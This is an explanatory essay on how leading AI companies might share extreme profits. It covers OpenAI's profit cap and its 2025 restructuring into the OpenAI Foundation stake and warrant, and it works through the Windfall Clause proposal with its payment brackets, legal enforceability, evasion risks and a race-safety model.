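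Weiss points out that startups routinely grant investors vetoes over some board decisions, and Delaware law now expressly lets a company agree to seek a shareholder's consent before taking specified actions. An investor with enough bargaining power could therefore obtain a veto over safety matters. Investors may also have influence without a formal right if the company depends on their money or computers.

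This reply also weakens the case for the cap. If investors have no influence, they can't block good safety measures, but they can't force through dangerous products either, so what they want hardly matters. The cap's effect on incentives, good or bad, is limited by how much power investors have.

A cap also shifts the temptation to gamble from the investor to whoever receives the excess. Suppose Alpha could take a gamble with even odds of ending up worth $150 million or $50 million. The average price stays at $100 million, so Juliette's average payout doesn't change. Romeo's payout is capped at $50 million, so his average falls to $37.5 million, and the nonprofit's rises from nothing to $12.5 million. Similarly, OpenAI's nonprofit stood to receive very little of the first $275 billion and everything after that, so in purely financial terms it should have welcomed large risks. It also controlled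 the company. The safeguards were that its directors had a legal duty to the mission and most had no personal stake.

The problem remained after the cap was gone. In Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the signatories feared that the Foundation warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution and might influence the committee that can halt a model's release.

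### What defenders of the cap argued

The open letters put relatively little weight on the cap's incentive effect. Not for Private Gain (2025), published in April, listed the cap among the "checks and balances" that OpenAI adopted in 2019, and quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that such safeguards kept the company focused on its mission. But its specific complaint about removing the cap was that this might move a huge amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders. The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the cap and to obtain OpenAI's estimates of what the nonprofit would receive above it. For safety, they relied mainly on nonprofit control and on a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce.

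The second letter, in May, explicitly put the enforceable duty first. By then OpenAI had confirmed that it would remove the caps. Not for Private Gain (2025) said that this would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth to investors, but set that aside to stress the "singular importance" of the duty. This was sensible, because a board with such a duty can delay a dangerous release even if investors want it to go ahead, while a cap at best makes investors less eager for the release.

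Hedley offered investors' wish to get rid of the cap as evidence that it had affected their thinking. Weiss similarly notes in a footnote that investor pressure for the restructuring would suggest the cap was low enough to matter. But the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined because the company did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". Some may have objected more to the complexity than to the limit itself. Later investors also could not count on a cap anywhere near as high as the first round's 100 times.

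Since October 2025, all of OpenAI's owners have held ordinary shares, which OpenAI describes as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". This puts them all in Juliette's financial position, with reason to support her safety feature but also Tern's dangerous product.

The case for sharing the gains doesn't depend on how investors behave. If Alpha adopts the feature and it succeeds, Romeo's $50 million cap sends $10 million to the nonprofit even if he voted against the feature. A cap too high to influence anyone can still matter a great deal in an extreme outcome. With a $500 million cap, Romeo would act just like Juliette at any price Alpha is likely to fetch, but if the company sold for $10 billion, the nonprofit would receive $4.5 billion.

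## The windfall clause

A windfall clause commits a company in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits, whereas a profit cap limits each investor's returns. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI then developed it. Their short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI.

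O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) added a formula, a contract outline and a legal defense in a full-length report, also titled *The Windfall Clause*. They presented all of it as a starting point for discussion and wrote that they were not very confident that companies ought to adopt the clause. OpenAI helped fund their work.

### Why the promise has to come early

The clause depends on companies making the promise before they know whether they will win. Suppose Tern, the fictional company from the earlier examples, would have to give away $500 billion if it dominated the AI market. If Tern has a 0.1% chance of getting there, the promise costs it $500 million on average, before adjusting for delay. If the chance rises to 20%, the average cost rises to $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. They also expected negotiations to be calmer while no company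 was vastly richer than everyone else.

A company that expects a windfall soon has the most to lose by signing, so a signature is evidence that the company does not expect one soon. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point to reassure companies that signing would not look like boasting, but it also means that the companies most likely to owe money are the least likely to sign.

### The windfall function

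The windfall function is the formula that calculates the sum owed from a year's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit before income tax, include the profits of subsidiaries, and divide the total by gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Their illustrative function works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

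In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world output of just over $128 trillion for this year, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The IMF's April forecast, in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), was $126.3 trillion. Using that figure instead would change the sums below by about 1% at most.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | In 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
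|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

If *P* is the year's profit and *Y* is gross world product, the company owes:

- nothing, if *P* is no more than 0.001*Y*
- 0.01 × (*P* − 0.001*Y*), if *P* is between 0.001*Y* and 0.01*Y*
- 0.00009*Y* + 0.2 × (*P* − 0.01*Y*), if *P* is between 0.01*Y* and 0.1*Y*
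- 0.01809*Y* + 0.5 × (*P* − 0.1*Y*), if *P* is higher still

A company with a profit of $300 billion, about 0.23% of world output, would owe 1% of the $172 billion above the first threshold. That comes to $1.72 billion, or 0.6% of its profit.

A company with a profit of $5 trillion, about 3.9% of world output, would owe $11.5 billion from the second bracket. It would also owe $744 billion, which is 20% of the $3.72 trillion in profit above the next threshold. The total is about $756 billion, or 15% of its profit.

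The low second bracket is mainly meant to get both sides used to the arrangement through small payments before much money is at stake. Its 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached the third bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket.

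Because the thresholds rise with the world economy, a company owes less on the same profit when world output is higher. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 owes $488 billion, assuming world output that year is the forecast $268 trillion (profit and output are in 2010 dollars).

The sum also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company earning $6 trillion this year would owe about $956 billion, but five companies earning $1.2 trillion each would owe less than $54 billion in total. The clause was designed for a world with one or two dominant AI companies. If many companies are strong, as OpenAI now expects, the clause could raise little even if total AI profits were enormous.

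A company that reinvests everything it earns may also owe nothing for many years. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value as an alternative trigger, since shareholders would object if managers tried to push it down. However, a company could then owe money in a year without profits. In another of their variants, the company hands over shares instead of cash when its value passes a set level. Anthropic's planned share grants resemble this design.

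### Who receives the money

The company would sign a contract with a "distributor", a separate body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programs or publicizing the company's gifts, the clause is an ordinary binding contract. If it promises nothing, American courts can often still enforce the clause as a charitable pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a standard legal illustration in which a donor pledges $100,000 to a university in five installments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate still owes the other three. Courts in California and New York also require someone to have acted on the pledge, which a distributor could do by preparing to receive the money.

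The 2020 report sketches three possible distributors:

- A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, whose expert managers would make grants to the most cost-effective projects they could find.
- A Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- An AI for Good Fund, whose oversight body would divide the money among teams using AI to pursue goals such as the United Nations' development targets.

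Split equally among roughly 8.2 billion people, the $1.72 billion in the first case would come to about 20 cents each, and the $756 billion in the second to about $90. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the plan should consist only of cash for everyone, because some health programs do more good per dollar.

The choice of distributor also affects whether the clause survives. The two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a distributor run by the company's friends could reduce or forgive the debt. The first proposed design would give an outside party the right to sue if managers neglect the fund's purpose. Such a right seems essential for any distributor, and it should cover decisions to renegotiate.

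### Can directors promise this much?

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may give its money to charity if they think the gift serves the company's interests, for instance by creating goodwill. Courts rarely second-guess that judgment, but they require the gift to be reasonable and treat the federal limit on corporate tax deductions for charity, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. A payment of 15% of profits would exceed that. In the only Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a museum donation came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court approved it without deciding which figure was right.

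O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs, regardless of what it ends up costing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company that size, but in 2005 nobody knew the options would be worth so much.

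*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost by assuming a 1% chance that a company starts earning $5 trillion a year in 2060 and then owes $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is $649 million as of 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The paper discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion. A large company's charitable budget could cover either amount.

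The expected cost of signing is much higher for a leading AI company in 2026. If such a company has a 5% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2036 onward, and world output stays at today's level, the same calculation puts that cost at about $160 billion. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation earlier in the year as close to $1 trillion, so the expected cost would be a substantial part of what a leading company is worth. Its directors could no longer call the cost trivial, though they could still argue that goodwill and political protection justified it.

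Public benefit corporations can more easily justify sharing a windfall. Anthropic's charter, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), commits the company to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so sharing one should fit well within its directors' balancing duty. The 2020 argument therefore matters most for conventional corporations such as Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind.

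A shareholder might also wait until the windfall arrives and then ask a court to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would probably fail. Delaware courts normally allow three years from the original decision to challenge a breach of directors' duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986, and the court refused to treat each payment under it as a new wrong. Courts are also reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent third party. They have occasionally done so when the third party helped directors breach their duties, as in the *Revlon* takeover case. This risk gives companies another reason to choose an independent distributor.

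### What a company would gain by signing

A company that signed the clause could benefit long before it made any large payment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that customers might prefer such a company and that AI researchers might accept lower pay to work there. In one study they cite, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. A promise about remote future profits would probably have a much smaller effect.

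Protection from governments may be worth more. A company that takes over much of the world economy while many people lose their jobs could face punitive taxes or nationalization. Foreign governments would have less reason to seize its assets if their own citizens were due a share of the profits. The 2020 report gives the historical parallel of a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization. In 1946 the company offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare, but the governor declined, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits.

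A company can get some of these benefits by committing to less. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were describing plans to share their wealth, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that neither had settled how the plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. If vague plans earn most of the goodwill, a company has little reason to accept a formula that a court could enforce.

### A race in which everyone signs

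*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a different reason to sign. In its model, which builds on an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the clause makes a race to build powerful AI less dangerous, and companies can gain enough from the added safety to make up for the profits they give away.

Each company has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". When *e* = 1, losing is as bad for a company as a disaster.

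When companies know each other's capabilities, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. If its lead is Δ and enmity is *e*, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1.

Now suppose every company has promised to give away a fraction τ of the prize. Companies get some satisfaction from the donation whoever makes it, and value each donated dollar at 1 − *d* times a dollar of their own winnings. The clause has two effects:

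- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), because winning and losing now differ less. The leader responds by being more careful.
- It multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τ*d*, because the winner would rather have kept the money.

With *d* = 0.2 and a pledge of half the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.36. If the pledge covers the whole prize, nobody gains by winning, so the leader takes every precaution. Both companies then have a payoff of 0.8, four times what the leader could expect without the clause.

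Bova and colleagues first consider companies that sign before they know who will lead. In their standard case, with two companies, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, both will pledge everything if a donated dollar is worth at least about 58 cents to them (*d* of at most about 0.42). With five companies, their formula lowers this threshold to 33 cents, because a more crowded race is more dangerous and companies will pay more to make it safe. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can hold out while others give.

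These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single winner, that a disaster hurts all companies equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The model also assumes that the winner pays. The value of *d* matters most. Investors who care only about their own money would value a donated dollar at nothing, so *d* would equal 1 and they would refuse to sign.

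A low *d* is easier to defend if the disaster would kill everyone, since nearly anyone would give up a fortune to stay alive. But people who reason that way should also much prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Enmity would then be low, and the race would be fairly safe even without a clause.

The paper also considers whether companies would want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, and concludes that this would be rare. Its equations suggest otherwise for the leader, which prefers a pledge of the whole prize to no clause only if its safety level without the clause would be 1 − *d* or less. In the standard case, where *d* = 0.2, a leader ahead by more than 0.4 would rather withdraw. With *d* at that value and capabilities drawn at random, the leader would rather withdraw in 64% of two-company races and 33% of five-company races.

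Bova and colleagues note that a clause does not benefit a leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe, and that a winning company would want to weaken a strong clause. For example, a leader ahead by 0.45 would want to cut the pledge from the whole prize to about 12% of it, just enough to make full safety worthwhile.

If the leader withdrew, the damage to safety in this model would be limited, because a leader with a comfortable margin is careful anyway. But the people due to receive the money would lose it when one company was far ahead, which is the situation the clause was written for. So in the model companies have a good reason to sign early, but the contract would still have to bind a leader that wanted to leave.

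### Hiding or moving the profits

A signer could try to book its windfall in a subsidiary or parent company. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract bind the parent and count the whole group's profits. The signer could not lawfully pay the money out as dividends first, because dividends have to come from what remains after a company's debts, including what it owes under the clause.

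A more serious problem is that a signer could sell its AI business to a company that never signed. *The Windfall Clause* replies that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the distributor would get its share and the seller would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. That works if everyone already knows what the business is worth. But if a signer sells its technology early, while success is uncertain, for a profit of $1 trillion, it falls below the 20% bracket and owes less than $9 billion. The buyer owes nothing, even if it later earns $5 trillion a year. A contract could require any buyer of the company's main technology to sign as well, though that would lower the sale price and make the clause more expensive to accept.

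A company could reduce its profit without concealing anything. It could pay its staff enormous bonuses, or pay high prices to a cloud provider that also owns its shares, and these expenses would be deducted before profit was calculated. It could also keep spending on research. O'Keefe and colleagues want to allow sensible reinvestment, which a court would find hard to tell apart from evasion.

In a 2020 critique posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. His figures fit a clause that takes nearly everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative function, the company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it could rationally spend only up to that amount. Leike's point still holds,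 since even 1% of that sum would pay for $20 billion of legal work a year.

### Rivals that have not signed

Investors choosing between two similar AI companies should prefer the one that hasn't promised part of its profits to charity. The clause could therefore leave the more public-spirited company short of money and help a less scrupulous rival win. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates such incentives.

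One proposal is to pay the distributor in nonvoting shares instead of cash. The company could then raise money by selling preferred shares that rank ahead of the distributor's. This would protect new investors by letting them take some of the windfall first, but a company that needed a lot of capital might leave the distributor with very little.

Bova and colleagues' model requires every company to sign before the clause binds any of them. This solves the problem more cleanly, but it also lets any one company block the clause. Getting every serious competitor to agree would be hard among American companies alone, and harder if Chinese companies had to sign too. O'Keefe and colleagues found that Chinese company law encourages corporate giving, though they describe their analysis as preliminary.

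The disadvantage is limited. A signer gives up almost nothing until its profits pass 1% of world output, and it gives up 15% of its profits if they reach $5 trillion. Even then, an investor who thought the signer a fifth more likely to win than a rival that hadn't signed would do better to back the signer.

### Taxing the windfall instead

A government could tax the profits instead. It has more power than a charity to make a company pay, and voters can remove it if it spends the money badly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept both points and say that the clause should not prevent taxes. They reply mainly that tax revenue would go mostly to the country where the company is based, which would probably be rich, while a distributor could spend the money anywhere. In 2020 they also thought companies were more likely to accept a voluntary promise than governments were to agree on a global tax. *Democratising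 AI* (2023) treats the clause as a compromise in case taxes cannot capture a monopolist's windfall.

Public ownership has since gained at least some support in American politics. *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). A 50% stake would capture far more than the clause, without waiting for a windfall. The 2020 report warned that courts might require a government that took shares to compensate the owners.

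Proposals like this give a company more reason to sign, but the public might not want it to sign. If a promise of 15% persuaded legislators to drop a 30% tax, the public in the taxing country would lose money. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting a well-designed global tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. That would avoid charging the company twice, but the company could still use the promise to argue against new taxes.

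### Breaking the promise

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It might have better lawyers than the distributor, better AI to help them, and enough money to influence judges or legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues propose several defenses:

- choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement and wide reach
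- giving the distributor an ownership stake in the company
- making the company pay the distributor's legal fees
- giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court

The ownership stake is probably the most useful of these measures. A distributor that already holds shares doesn't have to persuade the company to hand anything over, though it still depends on the company to pay dividends and respect its rights as a shareholder. The paper admits that none of these measures would help much if the rule of law broke down. It also sets aside the question of who should control advanced AI, and the clause it proposes shares money while leaving every decision about the technology with the company.

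### Signatories and successors

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest commitment was OpenAI's profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent. Anthropic has instead promised shares through its planned Public Benefit Fund. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed that commitment but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract".

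The idea has lasted longest among people planning what to do with the money. The Windfall Trust, which shares its name with one of the 2020 designs, is a project to create a fund that belongs to all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes a version in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes a plan to pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the income floor. The project was still working on its legal form, its governance and how to distribute the money.

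Under the illustrative function, a company with a $5 trillion profit would owe $756 billion. If the trust started with the poorest billion people, each would get about $756, compared with about $90 if everyone received the same. But a company must first promise the trust money, and the 20% rate would apply only to its annual profits above $1.28 trillion.

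## What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and received in 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and gave up its residual claim on profits above the caps. In return, it received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that may give it more shares in 2040. OpenAI said the exchange created one of the world's richest charities, while critics called it theft. The claim it gave up had probably never paid the nonprofit anything, but could have been worth trillions if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders described.

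### From the 2024 funding round to the closing

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors received claims that would convert into shares once OpenAI restructured and lifted the cap on their returns. If it failed to do so within two years, they could ask for their money back. An investor who had put in $100 million would ask for a refund only if the claim was worth less than that by the deadline. Otherwise it would do better to keep the claim, or use the threat of a refund to negotiate better terms.

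OpenAI published a plan that December to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would run the business by itself. Independent financial advisers would work out how many shares the nonprofit should get, and the nonprofit would concentrate on charity in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have lost its control of the company and its residual claim.

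In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. The bid is a poor measure of what the residual claim was worth, because Musk owned a competitor and was seeking control as well as money. But the offer made it harder for OpenAI to give the nonprofit a much smaller sum.

The next funding round put more money at risk. Fortune's *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (2025) reported that the Japanese investment company SoftBank was the main investor. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

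In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still intended to replace capped interests with ordinary shares. By September it had valued the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s nonprofit parent company secures $100B equity stake*.

Microsoft also had to agree, since it could veto changes to the company's structure. Fortune reported that the negotiations caused tension between the two companies and that the final agreement lifted a limit on OpenAI's fundraising dating from Microsoft's 2019 investment. OpenAI made further changes after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and decided not to object.

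### What each side held afterwards

| Holder | Before the closing | After the closing | Value of the shares at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | everything above the caps, plus a capped claim of about $6 billion | 26% and the warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | at most about $104 billion | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | capped claims, and the convertible claims sold in 2024 and 2025 | 47% | $235 billion |

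The percentages come from OpenAI. Microsoft's three ceilings total $92 billion, and its old maximum is that total plus the first 20% increase on the largest ceiling.

Microsoft did well in the deal. If someone had bought OpenAI for $500 billion the day before the closing, Microsoft could have received no more than $104 billion. A day later, its shares were worth $31 billion more than that, and their returns were uncapped. In exchange, Microsoft gave up some of its power over OpenAI's fundraising, though nobody has published an estimate of that power's value.

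### The Foundation warrant

A warrant is a right to acquire shares in the future at a price fixed now. OpenAI has disclosed that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, with more equity the further the price is above the set level when the warrant expires.

A share has to gain about 16.6% a year, compounded, to rise tenfold in 15 years. The warrant apparently depends only on the share price at the end of that period, so it would pay nothing if OpenAI's shares rose twentyfold by 2035 and then fell back to nine times their starting price by October 2040.

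Suppose Tern, whose shares trade at $100, gives a charity a warrant to buy 100 million shares at $1,000 each. If the price is $1,250 when the warrant expires, the charity could pay $100 billion for shares worth $125 billion. Few charities have that much cash, but many warrants let the holder take the gain in shares instead. Here the $25 billion gain would be 20 million shares. At a price of $2,000, the gain would be $100 billion, or 50 million shares. OpenAI's warrant probably works this way, because the number of shares the nonprofit receives depends on how far the price has risen, whereas in a plain purchase the number would be fixed.

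The trigger depends on OpenAI's share price, not its total value. If the number of shares stays the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would take the company from $500 billion to $5 trillion. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by 50%, the company would have to be worth $7.5 trillion to reach the same share price.

That is less remote now than at the closing. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a November funding round at two and a half times the closing value. Allowing for new shares, the share price had roughly doubled. It would still have to rise about fivefold by October 2040, or about 12% a year.

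OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers, the exact set price, or what happens to the warrant if another company buys OpenAI before 2040. OpenAI has said that the shares and the warrant together put the Foundation in a position to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft held slightly more shares than the Foundation at the closing, so this claim depends on the warrant paying out or on Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the Foundation's.

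### The tax filing for 2025

The Foundation's tax filing is the best evidence so far of the warrant's value. It shows $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Times noted that the 26% stake did not include those rights.

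The $26.8 billion is very probably the warrant. The only financial holdings in the company that OpenAI has announced for the Foundation are the 26% stake and the warrant, and the equity figure covers the stake. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, describes the $167 billion total as shares and warrants. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 include a warrant liability, but does not name the warrant's holder. Some doubt remains because the word "warrant" does not appear in the quoted part of the Times report.

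If the $26.8 billion represents the warrant, it might be the year-end price of all the shares the warrant covers. A 26% stake worth $140.2 billion implies a company worth about $539 billion, so the warrant would cover about 5% of the company.

Accountants more often report the estimated value of the right to buy the shares. If the $26.8 billion is such an estimate, the warrant must cover more shares. Under the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing options, the right to buy a share in 15 years for ten times today's price is worth about half of today's price. This assumes a 4% interest rate and a share price that typically moves by 60% in a year. The warrant would then cover about 10% of the company. If the price typically moves by 50%, the right is worth less per share and the warrant would cover about 14%.

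Before any dilution, a warrant that paid out in full could raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to between 30% and 35%. The warrant would approach full payout only if the share price rose far above the trigger. At twenty times the starting price, a warrant like Tern's pays out half of the shares it covers.

### When the old claim was worth more than 26%

A simple model shows when the nonprofit would have done better by keeping its old claim. Let *V* be everything that OpenAI's owners eventually receive and *C* the total of all the capped claims. Under the old rules, the nonprofit's share of any *V* above *C* was:

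(*V* − *C*) / *V*

The old claim, *V* − *C*, is worth more than 26% of *V* when *V* is more than *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*. If the caps add up to $1 trillion, the old claim is worth more once OpenAI's value passes $1.35 trillion. If they add up to $5 trillion, the break-even point is about $6.8 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | 26% stake | Old claim if *C* is $275 billion | Old claim if *C* is $1 trillion | Old claim if *C* is $5 trillion |
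|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $225 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $1.1 trillion | $350 billion | nothing |
| $2 trillion | $520 billion | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion | nothing |
| $6.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion | $5 trillion |

The table leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's small capped claim. Even if the warrant raised the Foundation's stake to 35%, the break-even point would only move from 1.35*C* to 1.54*C*.

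The nonprofit gains most from the exchange if OpenAI is worth exactly *C*, because it then has 26% of the company instead of nothing. If *C* is $1 trillion, that gain is $260 billion. Its possible loss has no limit. With the same *C*, the exchange would leave it $480 billion worse off if OpenAI is worth $2 trillion, and $6.4 trillion worse off if OpenAI is worth $10 trillion.

### Why nobody outside OpenAI knows *C*

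The starting figure is fairly reliable, since Schizer's courtroom total of $275 billion is close to the financial columnist Matt Levine's earlier estimate of $272 billion. The uncertainty is about what happened to the caps afterwards, and what would have happened to them if OpenAI had kept them.

Most of it concerns the 20% annual increase, which may have applied to one ceiling or all of them. There would have been sixteen increases by the time the warrant expires in October 2040. If they applied only to Microsoft's $60 billion ceiling, and OpenAI had paid nothing out by then, *C* would be about $1.3 trillion and the break-even point about $1.8 trillion. If they applied to every claim, *C* would be about $5.1 trillion and the break-even point about $6.9 trillion.

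New investors would also have added to *C*. If those who invested $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted Microsoft's 2023 multiple of six, they would have added $732 billion in claims, nearly three times the original total. If they had insisted on uncapped shares, they would have taken a percentage of everything, including the part above the old caps. Either way, the nonprofit would have had less than the $275 billion column shows, although the company would also have had the new money.

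### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, thinks OpenAI's nonprofit gave up far more than it received. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he put the loss at more than $250 billion and wrote that one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others.

With Levine's $272 billion as *C*, the simple model gives a loss of $98 billion at the $500 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI at the closing. The loss is $250 billion if the company is worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is worth about $1.04 trillion. OpenAI's valuation has since passed $1.04 trillion, but part of the increase is money that new investors put in, and part may be a result of the restructuring.

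Even $98 billion is probably too high for a sale at the closing price, because it ignores those who invested in 2024 and 2025. If their claims had converted into ordinary shares, these investors would have owned about 17% of the company, worth $85 billion. Of the remaining $415 billion, about $287 billion would have gone to capped claims, including the first increase in Microsoft's ceiling. The nonprofit would have received $134 billion, made up of the $128 billion left over and about $6 billion from its own capped claim. It actually received the warrant and shares worth $130 billion.

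So the price was about right if OpenAI was certain to be worth exactly $500 billion, but its future value was uncertain. Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's expected profits come from scenarios in which it makes more than $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit's residual claim would have taken most of the gains in those scenarios. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of soon being worth $5 trillion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless, its average value would still be $500 billion. But under the same assumptions about the late investors, the residual claim would have been worth about $387 billion on average, three times as much as the nonprofit's new shares.

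This is the best argument that the nonprofit was underpaid, but it depends on when the $5 trillion arrives. If it arrived only in 2040 and every cap had been rising by 20% a year, the capped claims would have absorbed nearly all of it. The nonprofit would have received perhaps $80 billion, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. If only Microsoft's 2023 cap had been rising, the nonprofit would have received about $2.8 trillion. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends heavily on the clause about cap increases in investment contracts that OpenAI has never published.

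Others have made the case with much larger numbers. The journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI's value to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, which would have left Microsoft with less than 1%. Mowshowitz quotes this calculation but calls it "deeply silly" as a basis for pricing anything. But it does describe the kind of outcome that OpenAI created the cap for. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz also quotes, recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to return "all but a fraction" of such wealth to the world.

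### OpenAI's case for the exchange

OpenAI's main argument is that the nonprofit gets money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", or protection against the risks of AI. Money for protection is much more useful before the danger than after it. The old residual claim would have paid nothing for years, since OpenAI was far from paying out the $275 billion that came first. Zitron reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025.

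The Foundation's shares aren't cash either, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* pointed out, but it can sell some of them or borrow against them. That would have been very hard to do with a claim on profits above an uncertain threshold.

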